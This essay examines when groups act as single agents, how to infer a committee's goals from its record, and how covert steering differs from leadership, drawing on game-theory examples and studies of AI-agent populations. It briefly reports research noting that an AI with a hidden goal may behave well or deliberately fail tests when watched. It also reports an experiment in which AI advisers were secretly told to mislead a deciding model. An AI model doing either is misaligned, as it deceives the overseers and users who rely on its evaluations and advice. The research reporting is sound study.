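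Suppose a system can end up in a good state, which brings a reward with probability 0.9, or a poor state, which brings one with probability 0.1. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.7, and action 0 with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts a reward probability of 0.66 for action 1 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor picks action 1. If an experimenter swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.34 for action 1 and 0.74 for action 0, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that cared only about the reward would have made the same choices.

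Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds whatever the probabilities are, so the pair counts as one agent that maximises reward. A standard way of reading incentives from such diagrams had suggested that neither part has an incentive to influence the state of the world, although the system as a whole seems to have one. The proof settles this puzzle. Kenton and colleagues had already drawn a one-agent diagram that showed the incentive, but hadn't proved that it was a valid simplification.

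The match holds when the rewards or the effects of the actions change, but not when someone tampers with the critic, because the one-agent model has no counterpart to it. If someone froze the critic's predictions at 0.66 and 0.26 before swapping the rewards, the actor would still pick action 1 and receive 0.34 on average when 0.74 was available. Similarly, a board that relies on one adviser could behave as a single agent in every ordinary test and still be easy to redirect through the adviser.

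The proof also assumes that the critic predicts accurately for both actions, although the critic's payoff depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes. Before the swap, a critic that wrongly predicted 0.1 for action 1 would lose nothing as long as the actor kept picking action 0. Neither part could do better by changing alone, so the pair would stay at 0.26.

### Two agents with one payoff

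Members can get stuck in this way even if they all have the same goal. In another example from *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff:

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, because a mismatch has a payoff of zero. Both choosing 0 is therefore an equilibrium, as is the better outcome where both choose 1. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both. The consistency condition fails because the members' model has two possible results, while the one-agent model has only one.

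Two departments of a company might be in this position if each keeps its old software because the other does, though both would benefit from switching together. An observer who treated the company as one agent would predict that they will switch, but they may never do so. She would also be wrong to infer from the delay that someone in the company profits from the old software.

Whether the pair passes depends on how the agents reason. A best responder takes the other's choice as given. Jørgensen and colleagues also consider a *first mover*, who assumes the other will adapt to its choice. If both agents reason as first movers and each is right about the other's goal, both choose 1 and the pair passes as one agent, even though their payoffs haven't changed. Office colleagues could probably get the same result by talking, which fits Roelofs's view that people act on a common desire when they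 can settle on a plan.

### Ruling out a group agent

An auditor may want to establish that a set of people or programs does *not* form a group agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. It starts from a one-agent model that satisfies the consistency condition, and it requires that any change an experimenter could make in that model corresponds to some change among the members. It then adds two assumptions:

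- Each member's policy is fixed, whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The translation preserves every difference in the information on which the group's decision depends.

Under these conditions, the group is not a non-trivial agent, because such an agent's policy must differ between at least two situations. An experimenter could produce every situation in the one-agent model by making changes among the members. The members follow the same policies in every situation, so the group's policy is also the same in all of them.

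The assumption about information is needed because a careless summary can make a fixed policy look flexible. Suppose some clerks always send blue forms to V and white forms to a rival, and an observer records where each form went but not its colour. If the share of blue forms rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the office will seem to the observer to have changed its policy in V's favour, though every clerk is still following the same rule.

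The result could clear an office that follows fixed rules, but it doesn't apply when members learn or adjust to one another, as they do in most committees and firms. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a first example and leave a fuller theory for future work.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Few groups will satisfy the consistency condition exactly, so it is useful to measure how nearly a group satisfies it. Jørgensen and colleagues did this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The smallest had 99 citizens and the largest 412. Each country chose a pollution level *q* through a voting rule, and each citizen had the utility

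U = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *Q* is the total pollution of all five countries. The first term is the benefit of polluting at home, the second makes that benefit shrink as pollution rises, and the third is the harm from pollution everywhere. The values of *a*, *b* and *d* differed from citizen to citizen. The researchers then lowered citizens' values of *a* by random amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

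In the one-agent version, each country is a single player with a utility of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². If every country plays a best response, its pollution level is

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

Only the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B* matter. The researchers assumed that the interventions changed only *A*/*B*. For the first two voting rules below, they estimated *D*/*B* from how a country reacted when preferences changed only abroad. They trained a neural network to map the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences to a new *A*/*B* for each country. They used 1,000 sets of changes for training and 500 others for testing.

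They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it adopts the median of the levels citizens want. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline forecast always predicted the pollution levels that would have occurred without the interventions. For the random dictator rule, it used the average over many draws.

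| | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error of one-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| One-agent model compared with baseline | 95.0% better | 88.6% better | 9.3% worse |

The errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries. For the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the one-agent model is exactly right, because adding up citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form. The remaining 5 per cent of the baseline error therefore comes from imperfect learning by the network. No such proof exists for median voting, so some of its error could come from the one-agent model itself.

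Under the random dictator rule, much of the outcome depends on which citizen is drawn, because preferences vary widely. Leaving aside the harm from total pollution, one citizen may want about 3.4 times as much pollution as another in the same country. Neither forecast could take the draw into account, so even the baseline error is nearly four times as large as under the other rules. The simulation shows that a single steady goal poorly predicts what a country does when its ruler changes with every draw. It doesn't show that rule by one person prevents a country from behaving as one agent.

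### A fixed dictator passes

Jørgensen and colleagues did not simulate a dictator who stays in office, and the following inference from their equations is not theirs. If the same citizen always decides, the country's pollution level is the best response for that citizen's utility, which already has the form the researchers chose for countries. Setting *A*, *B* and *D* to the dictator's own *a*, *b* and *d* therefore makes the one-agent model exactly right, however anyone's preferences change, so the country passes the test perfectly.

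An invented example shows what passing the test does not establish. Suppose there is only one country, with three citizens. All three have *b* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.2, so each citizen's preferred pollution level is *a*/2. Their values of *a* are 4, 6 and 14. The table gives the country's pollution level under three rules, before and after an intervention that lowers one citizen's *a* by 3.

| Rule | No change | First citizen's *a* lowered | Second citizen's *a* lowered | Third citizen's *a* lowered |
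|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Third citizen decides | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |

A one-agent model fits every row. The country's *A* is the average of the citizens' values in the first row, the median in the second and the third citizen's value in the last. All three countries behave as one agent with a clear goal, so passing the test doesn't show whose goal a group is pursuing.

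The translation ω does contain information about that. Under the first rule, a change in any citizen's preferences changes the country's goal. Under the dictator, only one citizen's preferences matter. An investigator should therefore report which members' preferences affect the group's goal, as well as whether the group passed the test. This still wouldn't establish steering, because the constitution may have given the third citizen the power to decide. A group that is only a front for its founder, as Pettit describes, would pass for the same reason as the dictatorship.

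### What the test takes for granted

The test requires a causal model of the members. Kenton and colleagues show how to learn one by experiment. The experimenter varies one item while holding the others fixed, and records what responds. To find out whether an agent values something for its own sake, she cuts off that thing's further effects and checks whether the agent still responds to it. For instance, the mouse stops responding to the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position was only a means to the cheese.

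This procedure is guaranteed to recover the right model only under strong assumptions. The agents must be able to learn of every change and must play best responses after it. The experimenter must be able to impose any relationship between an item and its causes, which is possible in some software but not with a board of directors. For a human group, an investigator would usually have to rely on changes that happen anyway, such as a member's illness or a sudden rise in prices. These are weaker evidence, because whatever caused the change may also have affected the decision. The models also describe groups that have settled into an equilibrium, so they fit poorly if members are still learning how to deal with one another.

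The freedom to choose ω is a more serious weakness. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a way of explaining what happens inside neural networks. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, such mappings scored perfectly on a language task with networks whose settings were still random. The result concerns single networks rather than groups, but the same danger arises when a researcher learns ω from data.

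In the pollution model, some choice of ω fits every voting rule whose result depends on citizens' preferences in a fixed way, including a rule that raises pollution whenever citizens want less of it. Setting each country's *A*/*B* to twice the sum of its own pollution level and *D*/*B* times the world total makes the equilibrium formula return exactly whatever levels the rule produces. The low errors in the simulation show that the network found a regular pattern that carried over to new cases, but they are weaker evidence that the countries were pursuing goals.

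Jørgensen and colleagues let the context determine the restrictions on ω. In the pollution example, an investigator might require that a country's goal depend only on its own citizens' preferences and change in the same direction as those preferences. She should choose these restrictions before seeing the results. Otherwise she may tailor the goal to fit them, as with Dennett's lectern.

The form of the utility is also an assumption. The researchers gave countries the same kind of utility as citizens, which fit the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule perfectly but might not fit a real government well. With a more flexible form, more groups would fit, so the test would rule out fewer of them. Several different goals may also fit the same behaviour equally well.

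Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and did not test a real group. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, did collect data from working groups of AI agents, though with a different method. In Riedl's task, as described in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

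Riedl measured whether the agents' combined behaviour carried information about the group's future that their separate behaviour did not. He also varied their instructions at random. Agents with assigned personas developed stable differences, such as always guessing low. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement one another in ways that helped with the common task. Riedl concludes that instructions can turn a collection of separate agents into an integrated group.

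His method works on records of behaviour, without a causal model of the members or a guess about their utilities. However, it measures how closely the agents' behaviour fits together, and a group can be closely integrated without pursuing the goal an observer has in mind. To test whether the group has that goal, a researcher could change what the group gains from achieving it and see whether the agents adapt as a single agent with that goal would.

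## Inferring which goal a group pursues

Two investigators may agree that the purchasing committee behaves like a single buyer but disagree about what it wants. One thinks it wants the cheapest adequate product, and the other thinks it wants V to win. The causal-abstraction test starts from a proposed goal, so it doesn't tell them which goals to propose or how to choose between several that roughly fit. Each investigator can cite dozens of contracts in support, so they need a way to score both goals on the same record.

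### Scoring two goals on the committee's record

An investigator can start by listing the candidate goals, working out what each one predicts for every decision, and finding the decisions on which the predictions differ. She then calculates how probable the group's actual choices would be under each goal. Finally, she checks whether the best-fitting goal also predicts decisions made in new circumstances.

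The calculation can only find the best-fitting goal on the list, so the list should be broad. It should include the mandated goal, the goals that critics suspect, and mundane ones such as staying with the supplier the group used last.

For simplicity, suppose that every bid was adequate and that the list has only two entries, "choose the cheapest" and "choose V". Both goals predict V's 20 wins on the contracts where it was cheaper, so those wins don't favour either goal. On the other 40 contracts, the rival's 24 wins fit "choose the cheapest" and V's 16 fit "choose V".

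Committees make mistakes, so the investigator also has to assume an error rate. Suppose the committee picks the option its goal calls for 95 per cent of the time. Each correct prediction then multiplies the probability of the record by 0.95, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.05:

P(40 choices | cheapest) = 0.95²⁴ × 0.05¹⁶

P(40 choices | V) = 0.95¹⁶ × 0.05²⁴

Dividing the first by the second gives (0.95/0.05)⁸ = 19⁸, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁰. The record is about 17 billion times as probable under "choose the cheapest" as under "choose V", because "choose the cheapest" correctly predicts eight more contracts.

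The size of this ratio depends heavily on the assumed error rate. At 20 per cent, each extra correct prediction multiplies the ratio by 4 instead of 19, and the ratio falls to 4⁸, or 65,536. The calculation also treats every contract as a separate piece of evidence. If the committee had awarded eight of them in a single vote, they should count as roughly one decision.

### Bayes' rule and inverse planning

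The ratio measures how far the record should move someone, whatever he believed beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(G | D) = P(D | G) × P(G) / Σ P(D | G′) × P(G′)

Here G is a goal, D is the record of decisions, and the sum runs over every candidate goal G′ on the list. P(G) is the probability the investigator gave the goal before seeing the record. Even if he had initially thought "choose V" a million times more probable than "choose the cheapest", after seeing the 40 contracts he would think "choose the cheapest" about 17,000 times more probable than "choose V".

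The committee's choices are simple enough that an observer can see directly what each goal predicts. When goals take many moves to reach, she has to work out how a sensible agent would plan for each candidate goal, then judge which plan best matches what the agent did. This is called *inverse planning*. A closely related method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, searches for a numerical reward that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that maximises a given reward. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) treats inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning as equivalent descriptions of how people infer one another's mental states, provided that the agent acts optimally given its beliefs.

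Most versions relax that proviso with a noise model in which large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. For a buyer who wants the lower of two prices, the probability of choosing it is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)). If β is 1 and the gap is in thousands of dollars, the buyer picks the cheaper bid 95 per cent of the time when the gap is $3,000, but only 62 per cent of the time when it is $500. A win for V at $500 above the rival's price would hardly count against "choose the cheapest", but a win at $20,000 above it would count heavily. Because the committee's record includes prices, an investigator could use this model instead of a flat 5 per cent.

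### Reading a group's moves

When several agents act at once, an observer also has to work out who is acting with whom. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, extended inverse planning to this problem. They treat a team as one imaginary agent that controls all its members and maximises the sum of their rewards, with each member then playing its part in the joint plan. An agent outside the team predicts what the others will do and makes its own best response. An observer can nest these two kinds of planning to represent, for example, one hunter responding to two others who have joined forces against him. She then applies Bayes' rule to the possible structures:

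P(S | *s*, *a*) ∝ P(S) × Π P(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, S)

S is a structure of teams and rivals, *a*ₜ is what an agent did at step *t*, and *s*ₜ is the situation it faced. The product runs over all the steps so far.

Shum and colleagues tested the method on nine animated scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth one point to the hunter who caught it. A stag was worth 20 points, shared among the hunters who caught it, but at least two had to enter its square at the same moment. People watched a few moves at a time and rated how likely each pair was to be cooperating. One move was often enough for both the people and the algorithm to identify the teams. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one turned aside for a hare, and they quickly stopped looking like a team. In a second experiment, the algorithm's predictions of the next move correlated with people's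 at above 0.7, and the algorithm did better than a model without joint planning.

These results show that the algorithm reasons much as people do about such scenes. They are weaker evidence that it would be right about a real group, because they measure its agreement with human opinion. The algorithm was also given the values of a stag and a hare. An investigator looking at a committee doesn't know the rewards, so she has to infer the teams and their goals together. Nine members can divide into teams in 21,147 ways, before she assigns any team a goal. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that the computation scales poorly.

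Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise another difficulty, which faster computers wouldn't remove. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and so does an observer. Similarly, a committee member who votes against the supplier he favours could be honest, mistaken or trying to look impartial on a vote his side will win anyway.

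### When the better goal is still a poor account

The data favour "choose the cheapest" over the rival goal by 17 billion to one, yet it wrongly predicts the committee's choice in 16 of the 40 contracts for which V was more expensive. A committee that wanted the cheapest product and erred 5 per cent of the time would average three mistakes in 60 contracts, and its chance of making 16 or more would be about 3 in 100 million. The ratio only compares the two goals with each other, so it doesn't show that both fit badly.

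The natural repair is to let the record determine the error rate. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this by averaging over every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent. For decisions with two options, their formula gives a record of T decisions, of which the goal predicts *k* correctly, the probability

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, *k*)]

where C(T, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from T. On all 60 contracts, "choose the cheapest" is right 44 times and "choose V" 36 times, and the ratio falls from 17 billion to 241. On the 40 disputed contracts alone, the goals tie, because C(40, 24) equals C(40, 16).

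The two goals tie on the disputed contracts because a committee that wants V but errs on 60 per cent of them would make the same choices as one that wants the cheapest product and errs on 40 per cent. The 20 contracts on which V was cheaper break the tie only because a committee that erred so often would be expected to err on some of those too. If the investigator assumes that the committee errs less than half the time, "choose the cheapest" leads on the disputed contracts by about 8 to 1. Nearly all of the original figure of 17 billion came from assuming that mistakes are rare, which the record contradicts.

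Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that this problem is general, because behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how irrationally it pursues it. Any record of behaviour fits both one goal pursued well and the opposite goal pursued terribly. We can dismiss the idea that a committee tried to help V and failed 24 times only because of what we know about committees, since the 40 results are consistent with it. Such background knowledge matters more when both explanations are plausible, as when a ministry that overspends every year may be incompetent or may want a bigger budget.

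So many exceptions usually mean that the right candidate is missing from the list. The committee might prefer V up to some price difference, or the three regular members might explain the choices better than any single goal. Adding candidates can mislead, because a price limit picked after looking at the results will nearly always improve the fit. To reduce this risk, an investigator can choose the limit using 30 of the contracts and test it on the other 30.

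### Measures of goal-directedness

Another check is whether any goal predicts the behaviour better than an account without one. Orseau and colleagues built the averaging formula for this purpose. They compare agents, which pursue a goal more or less well, with devices, which respond to what is in front of them by fixed rules. Starting with even odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent.

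They illustrated the method with a triangle moving around a small grid that contained four coloured balloons. When it went in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was strongly favoured. When it went straight to one balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by about 940 to 1. In another case, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the model allowed only fixed goals, the device explanation was favoured by a factor of about a trillion. Once the model let agents change goals occasionally, the agent explanation was favoured by a factor of about 700 trillion. A company that has just changed strategy could look aimless for the same reason if an investigator treats the years before and after the change as a single period.

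MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the comparison with a score. For a choice among *n* options, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

MEG = max over β of E[ log P(choice | goal, β) − log(1/*n*) ]

P(choice | goal, β) comes from the noise model above, and E is the average over the agent's actual choices. The score measures how much better one can predict those choices from the goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.19 if it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always does. The same calculation, with each contract counted equally, gives the committee about 0.11 for "choose the cheapest" and 0.02 for "choose V".

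In a test on a larger grid, MacDermott and colleagues made the target area bigger and bigger. The score for the official goal fell, even though the agent always behaved optimally, because a large target is easier to hit by accident. Success at an easy mandate is therefore weak evidence that a group is pursuing it. If the committee's mandate were merely to buy from a registered supplier, and both bidders were registered, every award would satisfy the mandate, so the awards would give no evidence of whether the committee was pursuing it.

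A policy that does as badly as possible at a goal gets the same goal-directedness score as one that does as well as possible, so the committee's two goals tie again on the 40 disputed contracts. The score also depends on what the investigator measures. Any fixed policy scores the maximum for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so she has to define goals by their results, such as money saved.

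Later work has tried to separate effort from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what its own abilities would allow, on a scale from 0 for random behavior to 1 for full use of those abilities. An agent with weak abilities can therefore still score 1. Applying this to a group would mean finding out what its members could have achieved before concluding from a failure that they had a different goal. For example, a purchasing office with no engineers may buy unsuitable pumps year after year while trying to buy good ones.

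### Which evidence misleads most easily

Many groups leave no neat record of comparable choices, so investigators have to use other evidence. Some kinds of evidence are much easier to fake or misread than others.

Statements are the least reliable evidence of a group's goal, because they are easy to make and speakers tailor them to an audience, as with the tobacco company's public denials. They still help in listing candidate goals, and an authorised statement may guide what members do. But a group can recite a goal without pursuing it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's test of whether AI systems act with purpose, in which a system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect ranks only one level above a system with no goal.

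Budgets are somewhat better evidence because they involve real money. They mislead when spending reflects prices or old commitments. A school can spend more on heating than on books without valuing warmth above reading. The spending it protects when its income falls is more informative.

Rewards to staff usually predict behaviour better than budgets do, because people respond to them. A bank that promises to put customers first but pays bonuses for each new account will probably open many accounts. The managers who designed the bonus may have wanted satisfied customers and picked a bad measure of satisfaction. That would matter in deciding whether to blame them, but opening new accounts could still be the goal that best predicts the bank's conduct.

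Reactions to obstacles are harder to fake. Suppose a new rule bars supplier V from bidding, and the committee starts buying from V's subsidiary at higher prices. The goal of choosing the cheapest supplier can't explain that. The main risk is that an observer could mistake a group's giving up for a lack of interest, when the group just couldn't find a way around the obstacle.

An observer may also mistake an old habit for a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through small mazes towards a marked square. In some mazes it needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect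 that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who saw only these runs might conclude that collecting keys was one of its goals. An office can similarly keep collecting a form after the law that required it has lapsed.

The best evidence comes from decisions where two goals conflict and the group has to give one up, such as those on the 40 contracts where V was more expensive. Even these decisions can mislead if the group misjudged what it was giving up or knew it was being watched. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with a hidden goal may behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when doing so serves that goal. A committee that expects an audit, for example, could award every contract to the rival until the audit ends.

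### What experiments can settle

Past behaviour may not reveal what a group will do next, even if its goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of achieving as many successes as possible. The AI might hold either of two sets of beliefs. Under both, treatment A succeeds for 60 per cent of patients and treatment B for 40 per cent, so the AI chooses A and an observer can't tell which set it holds. Every patient then takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under one set of beliefs, A now succeeds for 80 per cent and B for 20 per cent, so the AI would still choose A. Under the other, A succeeds for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent, so it would switch to B.

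An observer who expected the group to keep choosing A might wrongly conclude that its goal had changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can sometimes rule out particular choices in new circumstances, and is more likely to do so if similar circumstances were already common. An investigator should therefore test the winning goal on modest changes, such as a new product line, before relying on it in a crisis.

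The best experiments change one thing that would affect the group's choices under one candidate goal but not another. The committee's employer could remove the suppliers' names from the bids. If V's more expensive bids stopped winning, the name must have mattered. If they kept winning, the likelier explanation would be something in the bids themselves, such as better specifications. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the experimenter can design the settings and see everything relevant, and if the agent maximises its utility and pursues exactly the same goal in new settings. They doubt that these assumptions hold for AI agents based on language models.

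Some goals can't be distinguished however the experimenter changes prices and names. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant target only through an intermediate result, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the target. Suppose some members want gifts from V, and V gives gifts only when it wins. They will vote as if they wanted V to win for its own sake. Observing how they vote after V stops giving gifts would distinguish the two goals.

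### The observer's part in the answer

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. One of their main arguments concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the committee may want the lowest price today or the lowest cost over the product's life, and an observer can't tell which from a record of purchase prices alone.

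The observer chooses the candidate goals, the error model and the results to measure. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this in their subtitle, which calls their definition of agency relative. But two observers who agree on those choices will get the same ratio from the same 60 contracts. If they disagree, they can often find a future decision on which their candidate goals would lead to different choices. If there is no such decision, an investigator who only wants to predict the committee can use either description. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Their objection does apply to anyone who reports a group's "true goal" without saying which alternatives she considered.

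### What internal documents add

Looking inside a group can help to separate its goals from its beliefs. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate program to decode the language model's internal activity into a map of where the model seemed to place itself and the target in the maze. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the errors came from a poor map rather than from not having the target as a goal, though with only four possible moves, some would match by chance. Minutes and emails can similarly reveal what a committee's members believed. If they show that the members had out-of-date prices for some of the 16 exceptions, those contracts are much weaker evidence of favouritism.

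Internal evidence may also be hard to decode, or may have no influence on what the group does. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from each network's internal settings which task it had learned. They did no better than chance, and argue that systems can realise the same goal internally in many ways. Arghal and colleagues did decode a map from a model's internal activity, but when they altered that activity to move the target, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They therefore don't claim to have shown that the map guided its moves.

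A strategy paper in a company's files raises the same doubt, since managers may have written it and then ignored it. A memo praising V by one member of the purchasing committee is good evidence of what he wanted. To treat it as the committee's reason, an investigator would also need evidence that the members who voted for V had read it and acted on it.

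## Telling steering from leadership, expertise and bargaining

The three regular members seem to have made a large difference to the purchasing committee's awards. But a good chair, a trusted engineer or a stubborn negotiator can also change what a committee decides, and few people would accuse them of steering it. An investigator needs a definition that distinguishes steering from leadership, expertise and bargaining.

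### Three conditions

A subgroup steers a group when all of these conditions hold:

1. The group would have acted differently without the subgroup's influence.
2. The result departs from the mandated goal and serves a goal of the subgroup's own.
3. The influence is covert or goes around the accepted procedure.

We can check whether each condition is necessary by dropping it and seeing which cases would then count as steering.

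Suppose two members secretly promise V their votes, but the other seven misread the price list and vote for V by mistake. The committee buys the more expensive product, and the two have acted covertly for their own ends. They tried to steer the committee, but V won because the others misread the list. If we dropped the first condition, the two would count as having steered the committee.

This condition must be applied carefully when one cause backs up another. If a contractor bribes two officials, either of whom can approve a payment, neither official makes a difference alone, because the other would have approved it anyway, but the two together do. Similarly, if six of nine committee members take bribes and five votes are enough, no single one of the six is necessary. An investigator who tests members one at a time would clear them all, so she should also test them in combination.

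Under the second condition, a clerk who quietly removes a forged bid from the file is not steering. She breaks the rules and changes the award, but the committee ends up with the cheapest adequate product. An adviser who skips a required second opinion and makes an honest mistake is not steering either. The condition leaves a gap when two adequate bids cost the same. A secret bloc that always breaks such ties in V's favour hasn't departed from the mandate to buy cheaply, so it counts as steering only if the mandate also includes treating bidders fairly.

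The third condition matters most for politics. Suppose voters elect a council to build housing, and five of its nine members argue in public for a park and win the vote. They have changed the result and departed from the mandate, but their opponents heard the argument and can campaign to reverse the decision. Without the third condition, winning a vote would often count as steering.

Either half of that condition is enough. A chair who openly refuses to count three votes goes around the procedure without hiding anything. Members who follow every rule but conceal that V pays them are acting covertly. Secrecy counts only when someone hides something the other members had a right to know. A secret ballot, which hides votes by design, normally doesn't count, and neither does a private agreement among party colleagues to take the same line. What members have a right to know depends on the group's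 rules and customs, so voting records alone aren't enough to decide whether secrecy counts.

### Seven cases

| Case | Makes a difference? | Departs from the mandate for its own goal? | Covert or around the procedure? | Steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair with a mandate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expert minority | Often | Not if its advice is honest | No | No |
| Open faction | If it wins | Sometimes | No | No |
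| Agenda-setter | Often | Sometimes | Only if she hides her purpose or breaks the rules on order | Sometimes |
| Secret bloc | If its votes or arguments decide the matter | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Founder with controlling shares | Yes | Sometimes | Not if he uses his votes openly | Usually not |
| Captured regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least at the start | Yes |

The three regular members of the purchasing committee could belong in the second row or the fifth. If they know that the rival's cheap pumps fail within a year and tell their colleagues, choosing V may be what the mandate requires. If V pays them, the same votes are steering. The record doesn't show whether each bid was adequate, so it isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

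The founder's shares carry votes under the company's rules, which other investors knew when they bought in. He would be harder to defend if he gave the directors private orders. In company law, someone who directs a board without sitting on it is a *shadow director*. In the last row, the industry that benefits is outside the regulator, so the subgroup is the officials who act for the industry.

### How small minorities move groups openly

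Experiments with populations of AI agents show that a few members can move a large group without trickery.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent usually remembered its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population. Populations of 24 agents still settled on a single letter.

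The researchers then took populations in which everyone already used one of two letters and introduced committed agents that always played the other. Once there were enough of these, the whole population switched. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the language model and on which letter the population started with. The lowest figure was about one agent in a population of 48, and the highest was 16 agents out of 24, which is a majority.

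With one model, populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. This model had no significant preference between Q and M on its first move, when it chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, but a preference for M emerged with experience. After failing once with each letter, an agent went back to M 85 per cent of the time if it had played M first, but went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time if it had played Q first. So a group can drift towards an option its members didn't favour at the start, even if no subgroup is pushing for it.

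Under the three conditions, the committed agents didn't steer anyone. They made a difference, but the two letters were equally good, so the group had no mandate to depart from. They also didn't break any rules of the game.

Experiments with people have used a similar design. Ashery and colleagues report that a 2018 study by Damon Centola and three co-authors supports a tipping point of 25 per cent. Estimates from theoretical models range from 10 to 40 per cent, and some observational studies suggest that minorities as small as 0.3 per cent have set off substantial social or linguistic changes. This range is so wide that no particular share of the membership is suspicious in itself.

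These figures don't apply directly to a committee that votes. The game rewards each player for matching a partner, so persistence works. On the purchasing committee, when every seat is full, the three regular members need at least two of the other six to vote with them. The investigator should find out how they get those votes.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a more similar arrangement, in which one AI agent reads the opinions of five others and then decides. The questions had known answers, and the researchers secretly told from zero to five of the advisers to argue for a wrong one. Most of the deciding models coped with one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, one model answered fewer than 10 per cent of the questions correctly.

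When a single misleading adviser lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, accuracy fell on most tasks, by about 10 percentage points for one model on one set of questions. Advisers that ran on more capable models were also more persuasive.

The advisers were acting on secret instructions, so this is evidence about deceit, but number, length and apparent expertise would probably also help an adviser who was sincerely wrong. Five advisers without such instructions generally left accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly, so listening to others wasn't harmful in itself. Both experiments used models well behind today's best, and newer ones may respond differently.

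### Why strategic voting is not the mark of steering

Honest people sometimes vote against their own preferences, so an investigator can't detect steering just by looking for such votes. Conitzer and Walsh give an example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters choose between *a*, *b* and *c*. The option with the most votes wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. The first voter chooses *a* and the second chooses *b*. The third likes *c* best, then *b*, then *a*. If she votes for *c*, there is a three-way tie and *a* wins, which is the result she likes least. If she votes for *b*, then *b* wins. She does better by misreporting her preference, although she has no secret ally and breaks no rule.

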